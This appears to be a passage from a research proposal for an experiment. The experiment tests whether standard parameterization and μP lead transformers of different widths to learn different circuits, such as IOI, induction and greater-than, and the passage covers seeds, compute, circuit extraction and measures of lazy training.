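| Data | the same 10 billion tokens in the same order |
| Scaling rule | SP and μP |
| Random seeds | five for each width and rule |

Twelve layers should be enough for IOI, because Pythia-160M learned the task with twelve, although the narrowest models may still fail. Ten billion tokens would take training past the point at which Pythia's name-mover heads formed. At about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, all 50 runs together would need roughly a third of the compute used to train Pythia-2.8B, not counting the search for learning rates. The search is important because the effect of a poorly chosen rate under SP could be mistaken for an effect of the rule. Weight decay must also be set carefully, since its scaling with width can undo μP's smaller updates late in training.

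Several seeds are necessary because the location of a circuit can depend on chance. Rivière and Trott (2025) found that the heads most important for telling apart the senses of a word were in different layers depending on the seed. *Position* (2026) cites this finding and argues that researchers should study mechanisms across many training runs.

Researchers should use the same extraction method for every model and set the threshold so that each circuit has the same accuracy relative to its model. Repeating the extraction on fresh inputs would show how much the circuits vary within one model. To compare algorithms, researchers could score each step as Tigges and colleagues did, and remove all the heads with a given role together, since a single head may matter less in a wider model.

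The experiment would also have to measure laziness directly in each model, for example by how much each layer's feature kernel changes and how much of that change comes from the layer's own weights. It could easily find no difference between the two rules, since Adam should keep most layers learning features under both. A third set of models, made lazy on purpose by lowering their richness, would show whether the method can detect a missing circuit.

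If SP and μP do lead to different circuits, the embeddings are a likely place to find the difference, because their updates shrink with width under SP. An induction circuit might not be affected much, since a model can recognize a repeated token even with random embeddings. A greater-than circuit could be more sensitive, because the model has to learn the order of the numbers, and a wide SP model might learn it in later layers instead. If a circuit changed with width under both SP and μP, while the measurements showed that the models were still learning features, laziness could not be the cause. The narrow models might be too far from their limit, or the extra width might have made another solution available.
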